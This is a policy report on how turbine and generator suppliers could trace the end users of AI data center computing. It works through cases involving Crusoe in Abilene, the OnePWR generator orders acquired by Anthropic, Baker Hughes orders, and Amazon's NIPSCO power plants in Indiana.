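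OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025, a month after the first turbine order. OpenAI's link to Abilene was public by then, and industry reporters may have made the connection earlier. According to Data Center Dynamics, reporters discovered the gas plant about a week after the announcement, when they found applications that a consulting firm had filed under a project code name. Code names also appear in the state's building records. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) registers "Crusoe Building 3" in February 2025 as "Project Plaid", lists Crusoe as the owner and records that the tenant is not funding the work.

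The main links in the chain were public by the time of the second order. *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*, Data Center Frontier's article on Crusoe's expansion of the campus to 1.2 gigawatts that March, describes Abilene as one of Stargate's main sites.

| Link | Public at the first order, December 2024? | Public at the second order, June 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crusoe is building for AI in Abilene | Yes | Yes |
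| Oracle and OpenAI will use the campus | Not officially | Yes |
| GE turbines are going to Abilene | Probably not | Five of them, in permit files |
| Destination of the other 24 turbines | No | No |

GE Vernova could have known more than this, particularly if its engineers had already seen plans for the Abilene plant. But in June 2025, news coverage could also have misled it. OpenAI was Crusoe's best-known customer, so a sales team might have recorded OpenAI as the user of all 29 turbines, although Crusoe had other projects.

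### The expansion changes hands

Crusoe planned to extend the campus beyond 1.2 gigawatts, with Oracle and OpenAI as the intended tenants. Crusoe started clearing land for two more buildings on November 2, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, confirmed that the company had considered expanding in Abilene and chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

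The reasons were commercial and technical. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* mentions failed financing talks, a winter outage at the existing buildings, and a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a much better generation of chips than the one planned for the site.

For a few weeks it was unclear who would lease the two new buildings. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the space, then approached Meta about leasing it, to keep out chips from its rival AMD. Nobody confirmed a deal with Meta. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced that it was constructing both buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to lease roughly 700 megawatts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*.

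Oracle and OpenAI had never finalized the lease for the expansion, so it did not strictly lose a tenant. The original eight buildings kept their tenants, and O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reported that Crusoe had completed two of them for Oracle and OpenAI and was still working on the other six.

If an equipment supplier had asked Crusoe in November 2025 who would use the Abilene expansion, Crusoe could honestly have answered Oracle and OpenAI, but that answer would have been wrong by the end of March. If the supplier had asked in mid-March who had paid to hold the space, the answer might have been Nvidia, which apparently wanted to choose the tenant rather than be one. For the original campus, the answer would have been Oracle, for OpenAI, throughout, because Oracle had signed a lease for those buildings while the expansion was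 still under negotiation.

Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2027 the two new buildings will hold chips equivalent to almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Anyone using a supplier's record from November 2025 to track large AI systems would have credited all that computing to the wrong company.

The change may also have affected turbines Crusoe had already bought. The 24 units with no public destination would produce about 820 megawatts, most of what the Microsoft plant needs. If Crusoe uses them there, turbines it ordered in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was its best-known customer, will power Microsoft's buildings. The figures fit, but so did Cleanview's total for the first plant, and Crusoe has not said which turbines it will use.

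A supplier wouldn't have learned of the change from permit records. TCEQ's summary of the application for additional generating equipment lists Crusoe Energy Systems LLC as the applicant and "data center buildings" as the purpose. The site name, registration number and coordinates match those of the existing plant, although the new Microsoft campus is next door to OpenAI's. In July, four months after the Microsoft announcement, Floodlight still described the 41 turbines as an expansion of Stargate. That may be right for some of them, since the application is for nearly 1,400 megawatts and Microsoft's plant is to have 900.

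Even a supplier that knows Microsoft is the tenant may not know who will use the computing. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips but only as the "likely" user. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still owns about 27% of it. The lease alone would not rule out OpenAI returning to the expansion as Microsoft's customer, though O'Brien presents the deal as a sign that the two companies are drifting apart, which makes that less likely.

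### Thirteen turbines for "upcoming" projects

The announcement of Crusoe's next big turbine purchase gave even less detail. In April 2026, PROENERGY (2026), a manufacturer in Missouri, announced a contract to supply Crusoe with 13 of its 50-megawatt PE6000 units, 650 megawatts in total, by the summer of 2027. PROENERGY said Crusoe would install them "to power upcoming hyperscale datacenter projects", but named neither a site nor a tenant.

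In this case an outsider can make a good guess. Crusoe had applied in January for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at its Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle. According to Cleanview, the application lists 20 turbines, of which exactly 13 are PE6000s. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reported from county tax filings that Crusoe has also agreed to sell the Goodnight project to Google, so the turbines may well be for Google. Neither PROENERGY nor Crusoe has confirmed the match, and the plural "projects" could include other sites. Google, like Microsoft, might also rent the computing to someone else.

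The Goodnight application also shows how a turbine's buyer can be missing from the original designer's customer list. It describes the PE6000 as "based on the General Electric LM6000 turbine but manufactured by ProEnergy". The other seven turbines are based on the same GE design and come from Dynamis Power Solutions. A rule that covered only GE Vernova's direct sales would miss all 20 turbines.

Crusoe made a similar purchase two months later, when Bergen Engines agreed to supply it with about 750 megawatts of gas engines for AI data centers in the United States, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026). Only 438 megawatts were under contract, and the rest were covered by a letter of intent. Crusoe may have had even less reason to choose a site for the engines not yet under contract.

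### What the developer's name reveals, and what the lease would add

A supplier can learn much more from a turbine order by Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, than from a utility's order, which shows only that someone needs electricity. GE Vernova, PROENERGY and Bergen Engines could all have easily met a simple KYC duty, because they could identify the customer as Crusoe, a real company with a public track record, and the purpose as powering AI data centers. That would be enough for a regulator who wanted to know which orders are related to AI.

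Knowing that Crusoe is the buyer would not be enough to identify the compute user, because Crusoe builds for several competing companies. By mid-2026 its known customers included Oracle (for OpenAI), Microsoft and Google. It was also building a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming for an unnamed tenant. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in June that Crusoe had paused construction there at the customer's request. If Crusoe had bought turbines for Wyoming, it might have wanted to move them to another site for another customer during the pause.

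A supplier could narrow down who would use the computing by asking the developer which site the equipment was for, whether a tenant had signed a lease, which buildings it covered, and whether the tenant would run its own models or sell computing to others. For the first eight buildings in Abilene, Crusoe could have named its tenant, Oracle. But OpenAI's contract for the computing was with Oracle, so a supplier that asked only who held the lease would have recorded Oracle as the user. Crusoe also knew about OpenAI, whose project was well publicized, but a developer might not know all of a cloud company's customers.

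It is especially useful to ask whether the tenant has signed, because an expected tenant may never do so. In November 2025, nobody had signed for the Abilene expansion. A supplier that recorded only the expected tenant, and not the missing signature, would have had no reason to ask again before shipping the equipment. Even a signed lease can end or change, as the pause in Wyoming suggests, and Crusoe would hear of it long before a turbine maker did.

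### Why a developer keeps its tenant's name to itself

Developers often order turbines before they have a tenant, and Crusoe can use the same model at many sites. If it doesn't commit the turbines to one site, it can send them wherever a customer needs power first. If Crusoe had publicly promised turbines to OpenAI's expansion, it would have had to explain in March 2026 what would happen to them.

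Naming a prospective tenant during negotiations can cost the developer money. A tenant that knows it is the only bidder can ask for a lower rent, and one that knows about a rival may bid more or walk away. Crusoe had two large buildings to fill after Oracle and OpenAI withdrew. Nvidia's reported deposit, made even though it was not seeking space for itself, suggests how much competitors care about who occupies such a site.

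Tenants also have reasons to keep leases private. Competitors can infer from a lease's size and date how much computing a company expects to have, and roughly when. The news can also move a listed company's share price. Shareholders were already suing Oracle over its disclosures about its data centers when the reports about Abilene appeared. Oracle called those reports "false and incorrect" but did not say whether it had dropped the expansion lease.

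Floodlight found that many developers require nondisclosure agreements even from residents, and they are probably no more open with their suppliers. A turbine maker that learns the tenant's name may mention it to another customer, or offer to sell the tenant its next power plant without going through Crusoe.

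## An order older than its known user: the OnePWR generators

Crusoe kept its turbine orders while its tenants changed, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reportedly took over an order for a large block of generators from OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas. The deal became public in November 2026. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier, probably without knowing whose computers they would power.

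### From OnePWR to Anthropic

OnePWR usually installs generators at a customer's site, owns them and sells the customer the electricity. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power because it reaches the customer without passing through the utility's meter. Strain on the grid is pushing data center operators toward it, according to *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025).

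The *Financial Times* first reported the deal on November 8, and Stan (2026) summarizes its article in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. OnePWR had ordered the generators but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. In late September it agreed instead to pay $3.4 billion for the generator orders, which cover 1.7 gigawatts, and for their installation. It did not buy OnePWR, and no OnePWR employees moved to Anthropic. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, calls this the largest known single purchase of power generation equipment by an AI developer. Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that the generators should become available over the next two years.

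OnePWR's announcements suggest that it bought equipment before finding customers for it. In February 2026, OnePWR Solutions (2026) said it had more than 400 megawatts of equipment in stock and expected over 800 more within 24 months. It invited inquiries about the stock, so at least some of the machines apparently had no customer. It spoke of demand from "industrial and commercial sectors" and did not mention data centers.

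A month later, Caterpillar (2026) did mention data centers when it announced a collaboration with OnePWR and Vero3, a carbon storage company. OnePWR would "build, own and operate" power plants for data centers and other critical facilities, starting with a 500-megawatt site. Caterpillar therefore knew at least six months before the Anthropic deal that OnePWR wanted to serve data centers. Caterpillar did not name a customer in the announcement, and the 500 megawatts may be unrelated to the generators that Anthropic took over.

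OnePWR's February figures add up to at least 1.2 gigawatts, well below the reported 1.7. OnePWR may have left out machines due after the 24 months, or ordered more in the meantime.

### How much of this anyone has confirmed

The account rests largely on a *Financial Times* report that cited one person who knew about the deal. Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the newspaper. Many other outlets carried the story, mostly repeating that report. The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026), published on November 27, still relied on press coverage.

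One piece of separate evidence comes from OnePWR's side of the deal. In late September, the investment bank Piper Sandler posted a notice that it had advised OnePWR "on its sale of power generation platform to a frontier AI lab". Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) quotes the notice and reports that it valued the deal at $3.4 billion. Only a handful of companies are frontier AI labs, meaning developers of the most advanced AI models, so the public could have narrowed down the buyer about six weeks before the *Financial Times* named Anthropic. The notice supports the seller, the price and the type of buyer, but Anthropic's name, the Caterpillar order and its date still depend on the newspaper's report.

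Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, helps explain why Anthropic might want generators. Hong quotes several passages about energy, including a warning that generators, turbines and transformers can take years to obtain, but none about OnePWR. Some of the data centers where Anthropic has contracted for computing already depend on their own gas plants, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech article on the filing.

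The purchase would still be unusual for Anthropic, which rents most of what it uses. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The OnePWR deal is worth about seven times as much.

The filing also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, presents it as a move toward Anthropic having its own data centers. Partners would provide the land and power and run the data centers day to day, and Anthropic would lease the computing equipment. Anthropic began signing contracts for the plan around September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The OnePWR deal dates from about the same time, so the generators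 may be for these data centers.

Nobody has reported where the generators will go. Texas is a natural guess, since Anthropic announced plans in 2025 for data centers there and in New York. OnePWR is also based in Texas, but the seller's location is poor evidence of the buyer's site because generators can be shipped.

News reports also disagree about the type of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* calls them turbines and says they were "already in use", which seems to conflict with its description of unfilled orders. LB.ua and The Legal 500 describe gas engines. A reporting rule limited to turbines might therefore miss all 1.7 gigawatts.

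### When an order changes hands

How much Caterpillar learned about Anthropic depends on how the orders were transferred. The contracts are not public, but what was likely can be inferred from the general rules on assignment.

In most of the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code supplies the default rules for selling goods. A buyer can usually assign its right to receive the goods without asking the seller. The main exceptions are contracts that forbid it and transfers that would materially increase the seller's burden or risk. The original buyer still owes the price if the new one fails to pay, and needs the seller's agreement to get out of the contract.

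Makers of expensive equipment commonly replace these defaults with a clause that forbids assignment without their written consent. A generator order runs for years and the buyer pays in installments, so the manufacturer wants to know that a new buyer has the money. The manufacturer may also have to change the delivery address, warranty and service plan. Contracts often let a buyer pledge its rights to a lender without this consent.

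If OnePWR's contract had such a clause and the orders passed directly to Anthropic, Caterpillar would have learned Anthropic's name before agreeing. It could also have asked about the site, and would have had some power to insist on an answer because it could refuse consent. A request to assign an order would be an obvious time for a manufacturer with a KYC duty to check the new customer.

But there are at least three ways in which Anthropic could have acquired the generators without becoming Caterpillar's buyer of record:

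- OnePWR could stay in the contract, take delivery and resell the machines to Anthropic.
- OnePWR could have put the orders in a special-purpose company and sold that company to Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic did not buy OnePWR itself, which leaves this possibility open.
- Any machines already in OnePWR's stock belonged to OnePWR once it had paid for them, and an owner can normally sell its property without asking the manufacturer.

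Piper Sandler's phrase "power generation platform" could describe any of these, or an ordinary assignment. A change-of-control clause, which requires the manufacturer's consent when the buyer gets a new owner, would cover the special-purpose company but not the other two.

Other technology companies have obtained power equipment by buying other companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought the energy developer Intersect, according to LB.ua, and SpaceX bought APR Energy, which Tom's Hardware describes as owning more than a gigawatt of trailer-mounted generators. Any equipment contracts that Intersect or APR Energy had already signed could have stayed in their names. In that case, the acquisitions would not have triggered screening by a manufacturer that screened only new buyers.

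Caterpillar sells much of its equipment through independent dealers, so it may also be one step further from the buyer than the news reports suggest. If a dealer signed the contract with OnePWR, the dealer would have received the request for consent. A KYC duty on manufacturers would then have to cover dealers too, or require them to pass the name on.

### If OnePWR had sold electricity instead

Anthropic's first plan would have used the same generators and possibly the same data center. OnePWR would have completed its purchase, installed the generators and sold the electricity under a long-term contract called a power purchase agreement. OnePWR would have been Caterpillar's buyer of record from the order through delivery, and for as long as it owned the plant.

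If Anthropic was named anywhere, it would have been in the electricity contract. But under a plan like Anthropic Direct, the partner responsible for the site's power might have signed that contract, so even OnePWR might have dealt only with the partner. A lender would probably have learned more than Caterpillar, because a bank financing a power plant for one customer wants to know whether that customer can keep paying for 10 or 20 years.

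On the *Financial Times*' account, Anthropic came to own the orders because OnePWR ran short of money. If OnePWR had found a lender, the computing could have been the same, but Caterpillar would have had no reason to replace OnePWR's name in its records.

Selling electricity in this way is a growing business. Atlas, another power supplier, has agreed to buy about 1.4 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators for delivery between 2027 and 2029, CCE Online News reported. Atlas will give Caterpillar regular forecasts of its demand, Caterpillar will reserve factory capacity, and Atlas will own and operate the plants. Atlas can forecast how many machines it will need without naming a customer. Some of the generators can also provide bridge power, a temporary supply for a site waiting for its grid connection. Once the site is connected, Atlas can move the generator to another customer's site, and any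 customer name Caterpillar recorded at delivery would be out of date.

### Four chances to ask

The table assumes that Caterpillar had a look-through duty to ask about the compute user at four points: when OnePWR ordered, when Anthropic took over, at delivery, and at commissioning, when engineers start up and test the installed plant. It also assumes that the orders passed directly to Anthropic. For each point, it gives the most accurate answer that seems possible.

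| Check | Who is the buyer or owner? | Where will the generators run? | Who will use the computing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order, about autumn 2024 | OnePWR | Probably undecided | Probably no answer yet |
| Assignment, late September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic may know | Anthropic, if its plans hold |
| Delivery, by about autumn 2028 | Whoever holds the order by then | The delivery address, unless it is a storage yard | The intended user |
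| Commissioning, date unknown | The plant's owner | A definite site | The site's operator may know |

In 2024, OnePWR could have said who it was, who was financing it and what kinds of customers it hoped to find. It might not have been able to say that the generators were for data centers, let alone whose. If a form had required the end user's name, OnePWR would have been tempted to guess. If the law had forbidden the sale without that name, OnePWR could not have ordered ahead of demand, and the generators might not have been available to Anthropic in 2026.

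Anthropic's price, which works out at $2 million per megawatt, gives a rough idea of what the early order was worth. Atlas committed about $840 million for its 1.4 gigawatts, or $0.6 million per megawatt. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's price includes engineering and construction, but some of the difference may be a premium for getting the machines sooner.

At the time of the assignment, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it meant to use the generators for its own computing. That would have been the first useful answer about who would use the computing, but only a statement of intent. Anthropic could later assign the orders again, perhaps to a developer that builds and powers a data center for it. Caterpillar's records would then list the developer instead of Anthropic, even though Anthropic would still be the user.

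A check at delivery gives the supplier an address, but it may be where the buyer stores the equipment rather than where it will be used. By February 2026, OnePWR had received more than 400 megawatts of equipment that it had not installed. For any Caterpillar machines among that equipment, a delivery check would have given OnePWR's name and the address where it stored them.

By commissioning, the generators are in place, and the manufacturer or its dealer can often see what they are connected to. This stage can come soon after delivery. Caterpillar has another order, for 2 gigawatts, from American Intelligence Power for the Monarch data center campus in West Virginia. Heavy Equipment Guide reported that the equipment should be ready to deliver power within months of arriving. But engineers can test a power plant before any chips are running by using load banks, large electrical heaters that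 imitate a customer's demand.

Like GE Vernova, Caterpillar would have later chances to ask who will use the computing. Its agreement with American Intelligence Power covers maintenance strategy, spare parts and possible financing by Caterpillar's finance company, according to RER's *American Intelligence Power, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT to Deploy Two Gigawatts*. If Caterpillar lends the money, it will have particular reason to notice a change of owner, but not a change of tenant as long as the payments continue.

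Even accurate answers at all four points would describe only the computing that these generators power. Anthropic also gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use chips that SpaceX owns, according to UA.News. To find out what Anthropic runs on these companies' chips, a regulator would have to ask Anthropic or the companies.

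### Two orders from Baker Hughes

In 2026, Baker Hughes, an American energy technology company, announced two orders from buyers that serve data centers. Neither announcement names a compute user, so both orders are still at the stage OnePWR's had reached before Anthropic's involvement became public.

Baker Hughes (2026) announced in July that Dynamis Power Solutions had ordered 76 gas turbines with a combined output of about 1.3 gigawatts. Dynamis packages the turbines into mobile units and supplies them to other companies. The units are for "a wide range of data center projects & oil & gas applications", so some of the turbines may never power a data center. Others may power one only temporarily, since mobile units can move between oil fields and data centers.

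The other buyer, Twenty20 Energy, develops, owns and operates power plants for data centers. Baker Hughes (2026) announced in February that Twenty20 had ordered ten turbines with a capacity of up to 250 megawatts for its projects in Georgia and Texas. Deliveries start in 2027. Twenty20's chief executive, Geoff Lawrence, said the company was securing turbine capacity "at this stage" to be well positioned for later work. Twenty20 may already have customers for both projects, but the announcement mentions none.

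Baker Hughes would need to ask the two buyers different questions. Twenty20 has assigned its turbines to projects in two states. Baker Hughes could therefore ask before delivery who had agreed to take the electricity at each site, and then who had leased the data center. With Dynamis, it would first have to find out who had bought or rented each of the 76 units, and ask again whenever a unit moved.

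## An engineering contractor as buyer: gas plants for Amazon in Indiana

OnePWR ordered its generators before anyone knew whose computers they would power. In northern Indiana, by contrast, Amazon had already signed a contract for the electricity when Quanta Services and Zachry Group announced that they would build the power plants, but neither construction firm named Amazon. NiSource, the parent of a local electric utility, had hired the two firms to design and build the plants and obtain the equipment. When a contractor obtains the equipment, the buyer of record for a turbine may be a company that will neither own the plant nor use the electricity.

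NiSource's utility in the region is the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO). To protect NIPSCO's other customers from the cost of the new plants, NiSource set up a separate company, NIPSCO Generation LLC or "GenCo", to own them. GenCo has the same address as NIPSCO and sells it electricity, which NIPSCO sells to Amazon. If a turbine maker asked GenCo who its customer was, GenCo could truthfully answer NIPSCO.

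### How Amazon's name came out

NIPSCO and Amazon Data Services, Inc. signed their contract on September 18, 2025, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026), which approved it the following June. The public learned about the customer in stages:

- By September 25, a proposed air permit had made the gas plant public. NIPSCO confirmed that it had a contract with a data center but did not name the company, according to Indiana Public Media's *NIPSCO plans large natural gas plant to serve data centers* (2025).
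- On October 29, the glossary of NiSource's *Quarterly Report* (2025) included the term "Data Center Contract".
- On October 30, Quanta Services' *Building Upon Decades of Power Generation Experience* (2025) announced about 3 gigawatts of work for "a large load customer". On the same day, Zachry Group (2025) called it "a third-party customer".
- On November 7, NIPSCO and GenCo asked the state commission to approve a contract with "Data Center Customer #1".
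- On November 24, NiSource's *Powering Indiana's Future* (2025) named Amazon. Amazon issued its own announcement, as Energy-Storage.news' *Indiana utility to deliver 1.6GWh BESS for Amazon's data center expansion* (2025) noted.

Local readers could therefore have known for two months that the plants would serve a data center before they learned that the customer was Amazon. Neither contractor identified the customer as a data center, so both disclosed less than NIPSCO already had.

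Amazon had been under contract for six weeks by then, so either the contractors were keeping its name confidential or NiSource had not told them. The contractors probably knew, because the terms of their construction contracts gave them good reason to ask who the customer was. GenCo can cancel those contracts, for a fee, if the Amazon contract ends or the commission refuses approval.

The investment firm Blackstone probably knew as well. Its affiliates completed a $1.5 billion purchase of 19.9% of GenCo in October, according to McGuireWoods (2025), the law firm that advised NiSource. An investor is unlikely to commit that much without asking who will pay for the electricity.

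### Four gas turbines and a battery

The gas plants will stand near Wheatfield, in Jasper County, where NIPSCO used to burn coal. Zachry Group describes two units of about 1,300 megawatts each. In each unit, exhaust heat from two gas turbines will make steam for a third turbine, an arrangement called combined cycle. GenCo will install the gas turbines first and convert the units to combined cycle later. A 400-megawatt battery at another former power station, in Lake County, brings the total to 3,000 megawatts. Utility Dive reported that the companies expect to spend about $7 billion, including NIPSCO's new transmission lines.

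McGuireWoods and Energy-Storage.news both describe the project as two gas turbines. No one makes a 1,300-megawatt gas turbine, so a search of a manufacturer's sales records for two of them would find nothing. The relevant order is for four machines of a few hundred megawatts each.

Amazon's data centers are due to start drawing power on January 1, 2027, and could need up to 2,400 megawatts by the end of 2032. NIPSCO's other customers together should need about 2,300 megawatts in 2028. Quanta expects to finish the plants by 2032. Until then, NIPSCO will rely partly on capacity it bought from an existing power station, so Amazon could be running chips in Indiana for years before the last new turbine starts up.

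### Who bought the turbines

Neither contractor has named the turbine maker. In testimony filed with the commission in February 2026, four months before it approved the plants, GenCo's president, Daniel Douglas, said that GenCo had signed EPC contracts and "secured necessary equipment", including turbines. The commission repeated his statement in its *Order of the Commission* (2026) on the plants, but it did not mention transformers or record who made the turbines or who signed the purchase contract.

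"Secured" could mean that GenCo bought the turbines, that it paid to reserve slots, or that its contractors placed the order. Zachry leads procurement for the gas plants, which suggests the contractors are buying at least some of the equipment. But procurement can also mean managing orders the owner has already placed.

NiSource's finances are weak evidence that the contractors, rather than NiSource, ordered the turbines. At the end of 2025, the whole NiSource group had committed to buy about $103 million of plant equipment, far less than four turbines of this size would cost. However, NiSource counted its cancelable construction contracts at the amount it would owe if it canceled them, and it may have treated a turbine order the same way.

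NIPSCO may have been the first buyer of the turbines. GenCo could not act as a utility until the commission approved its structure on September 24, 2025, so NIPSCO applied for the plants' grid connections in August and planned to assign the agreements to GenCo. NIPSCO also contracted for 600 megawatts of capacity from the existing power station and later assigned part of it to GenCo. If NIPSCO reserved turbines in the same period, the manufacturer's records could list the buyer first as NIPSCO, then as GenCo, and then as a joint venture of Zachry and Quanta, while the data center customer stayed the same.

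The transformers may have a different buyer from the turbines. The joint venture is building the gas plants, but Quanta's work for NiSource also includes substations and transmission lines, and NIPSCO will own the transmission equipment. Manufacturers' records could therefore list one buyer for a transformer beside a turbine and another for a transformer at a substation a few miles away.

### Who signs for the equipment

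Under a turnkey contract, the EPC contractor promises a working plant, usually for a fixed price, and buys everything in it. The turbine maker's customer is the contractor, or a joint venture like Zachry and Quanta's. The owner normally has a say in the choice of turbine because it will run the machine for decades. It also usually takes over the manufacturer's warranty when the contractor hands over the plant. The manufacturer is therefore likely to know who the owner is, even though the owner didn't sign the purchase contract.

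Other owners buy the equipment that takes longest to deliver themselves and hire a contractor to install it, perhaps so they can join the queue for a turbine before choosing a contractor. Two Kentucky utilities ordered the equipment for a new unit at their Mill Creek power station from GE Vernova, according to Energy Connects' *GE Vernova's technology to help LG&E and KU*. POWER reported that the developer Advanced Power made its own agreement with GE Vernova for the Maple Creek gas plant in Indiana, which Bechtel will build.

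An owner can also order a turbine early and assign the order to the contractor later. This secures a place in the queue and still makes one company responsible for the finished plant. Otherwise, the manufacturer and the contractor may blame each other if a turbine fails a test. But assignment can make it harder to trace who will use the computing. An assignment from GenCo to Zachry would replace a company that knows Amazon's plans with one that knows less about them, whereas Anthropic's purchase brought a company that runs AI models into the Caterpillar order.

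The table shows how companies usually divide the records, though contracts vary. The manufacturer keeps its own copies in every case.

| | Contractor buys everything | Owner buys, contractor installs | Owner orders, then assigns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer of record | Contractor | Owner | Owner, then contractor |
| Drawings | Contractor, then owner at handover | Owner, with copies for the contractor | Owner, then contractor, then owner at handover |
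| Delivery records | Contractor | Owner, though the contractor may sign for the goods on site | Contractor, if the assignment comes before delivery |
| Acceptance tests | Contractor accepts the turbine, owner accepts the plant | Owner, often with the contractor's help | Contractor accepts the turbine, owner accepts the plant |

In Indiana, Zachry will lead commissioning, so it should have the test results regardless of who bought the turbines. The tests measure each turbine's power output and fuel use and check whether it meets its emission limits. Engineers can complete them without knowing who will use the electricity.

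### What a manufacturer needs to know

A turbine maker needs to know the site's altitude and temperature range, because hot or thin air reduces a gas turbine's output. It also needs the composition and pressure of the gas and the limits on emissions and noise. For the generator and transformers, it needs the frequency, the voltages on each side and the largest current that could flow in a short circuit. The grid operator may require the plant to help keep the voltage steady and to stay connected through a disturbance. The manufacturer also needs a delivery address and, for a large transformer, a route whose bridges can bear the weight.

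The manufacturer will ask how often the plant will start and how many hours it will run, because both affect wear and maintenance. For a plant on the grid, these figures describe its operating schedule rather than the customer's demand. The turbine maker for the Indiana plants can design its machines without knowing how Amazon's chips use power.

A plant that supplies a data center directly, like Crusoe's in Abilene, has to follow the data center's demand. Thousands of chips working on one task can start and pause together, so the manufacturer may need to know how quickly the load will rise and fall. Such swings would strongly suggest an AI data center, but they wouldn't show whose data center it is.

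Air permits make some of this technical information public. For the Tennessee Valley Authority's Paradise plant, the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet lists General Electric 7FA.05 turbines with a maximum capacity of 235 megawatts each and a 470-megawatt steam turbine. It also lists the maximum fuel use, natural gas as the only permitted fuel, and the equipment that reduces emissions. A purchase specification would add voltages and site conditions. None of the permit's entries would have to change if a data center bought all the plant's electricity.

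Technical documents sometimes reveal the purpose but not the tenant, as the permit summary for Crusoe's additional turbines did.

Even the delivery address may not show where the computing will happen. Amazon's contract with NIPSCO covers one or more data centers at one or more locations, to be listed in an exhibit. Vincent Parisi, who testified for NIPSCO and GenCo, identified one site, but only in confidential testimony. The turbine maker has to know about Wheatfield, but it could deliver all four machines there without learning where Amazon was building.

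As in Louisiana, suppliers of equipment for the data center's own substation have a better chance of identifying the customer. Amazon will take its electricity at transmission voltage, as some very large factories do. A company that sells several large transformers for a new site with no furnaces or refinery could guess that the site is a data center, and might learn the owner's name from the delivery instructions.

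### Building the power plant and fitting out the data halls

Quanta's announcement covers generation, batteries, substations and power lines, but does not mention data halls, the rooms that hold the chips. A contractor in Quanta's position needs the same technical information as the manufacturers, but for the whole project. It also knows how large the project is and how quickly the owner wants it. When a utility doubles its supply for one new customer, the contractor can guess the kind of customer even if the owner says nothing, but it has no technical need to know what is inside the customer's buildings.

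A contractor that fits out data halls usually learns much more. It has to know how much power each rack of computers will draw, whether liquid will cool the chips and where the network cables will run. From these details it can tell AI chips from ordinary servers, and perhaps which generation of chip the tenant has chosen. The tenant's engineers often want to check the drawings and inspect the rooms, so the contractor may deal with them directly even when its contract is with a developer.

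Amazon intends to build and operate its Indiana data centers itself, so a company that fits them out would know from the contract that Amazon is the customer. The suppliers of any backup diesel generators might know too, because Amazon will probably choose those machines itself, outside the contracts for the Wheatfield plants. When the Citizens Action Coalition, an advocacy group, asked for restrictions on how Amazon could use such generators, Parisi replied that the commission had no authority to tell Amazon what to use for backup power.

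However, the data hall contractor may not know who will use the computing, because Amazon can move a cloud customer's work from one group of chips to another without telling the contractor. The contractor may also have no reason to return once the racks are running.

### What a regulator would gain by asking the contractor

The contractor's main advantage is that it deals with many suppliers at once. Zachry could answer for the turbines, steam equipment and transformers at the Wheatfield plants, whereas each manufacturer could answer only for its own products. Asking a few large contractors about their projects would also be easier than asking every switchgear maker about thousands of sales.

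The contractor will also be involved when plans change. Amazon can cut its contracted capacity by 1,200 megawatts, half the planned maximum, by March 31, 2029, according to Benjamin Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition. Inskeep wanted the commission to consider holding back the second gas unit until Amazon had decided, but the commission approved both units. If Amazon used this option and GenCo stopped work on the second unit, Zachry would find out immediately, but the turbine maker might find out much later, particularly if it had already delivered the machines.

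But Zachry would hear it from GenCo or NIPSCO, and a regulator could ask those two companies directly. NIPSCO's contract with Amazon runs for 15 years, long after the builders are due to leave. The plants could then switch to a different customer without any contractor being involved. Michael Gorman, a witness for industrial electricity users, pointed out that GenCo could use them for another very large customer if Amazon no longer needed them.

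Indiana already requires NIPSCO and GenCo to know who their large customer is. The settlement that created GenCo bars the two from signing a power supply agreement with each other until at least one large customer has a contract with NIPSCO, S&P Global reported. The rule doesn't prevent anyone from reserving turbines before then. A later settlement, on the Amazon contract, requires reports to the commission on where the data centers are, when they receive power and how much they use. As the commission described it, Parisi's summary of those reports doesn't include the companies that rent computing from Amazon.

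Because of nondisclosure terms, a manufacturer can't count on the contractor to identify the data center customer, but a government may still be able to learn the name. Construction contracts that keep a customer's name secret commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. If a statute required Zachry to report the customer to the government in confidence, Zachry could probably comply without breaking its contract. But if the statute only required the turbine maker to ask, Zachry might have to refuse to answer.

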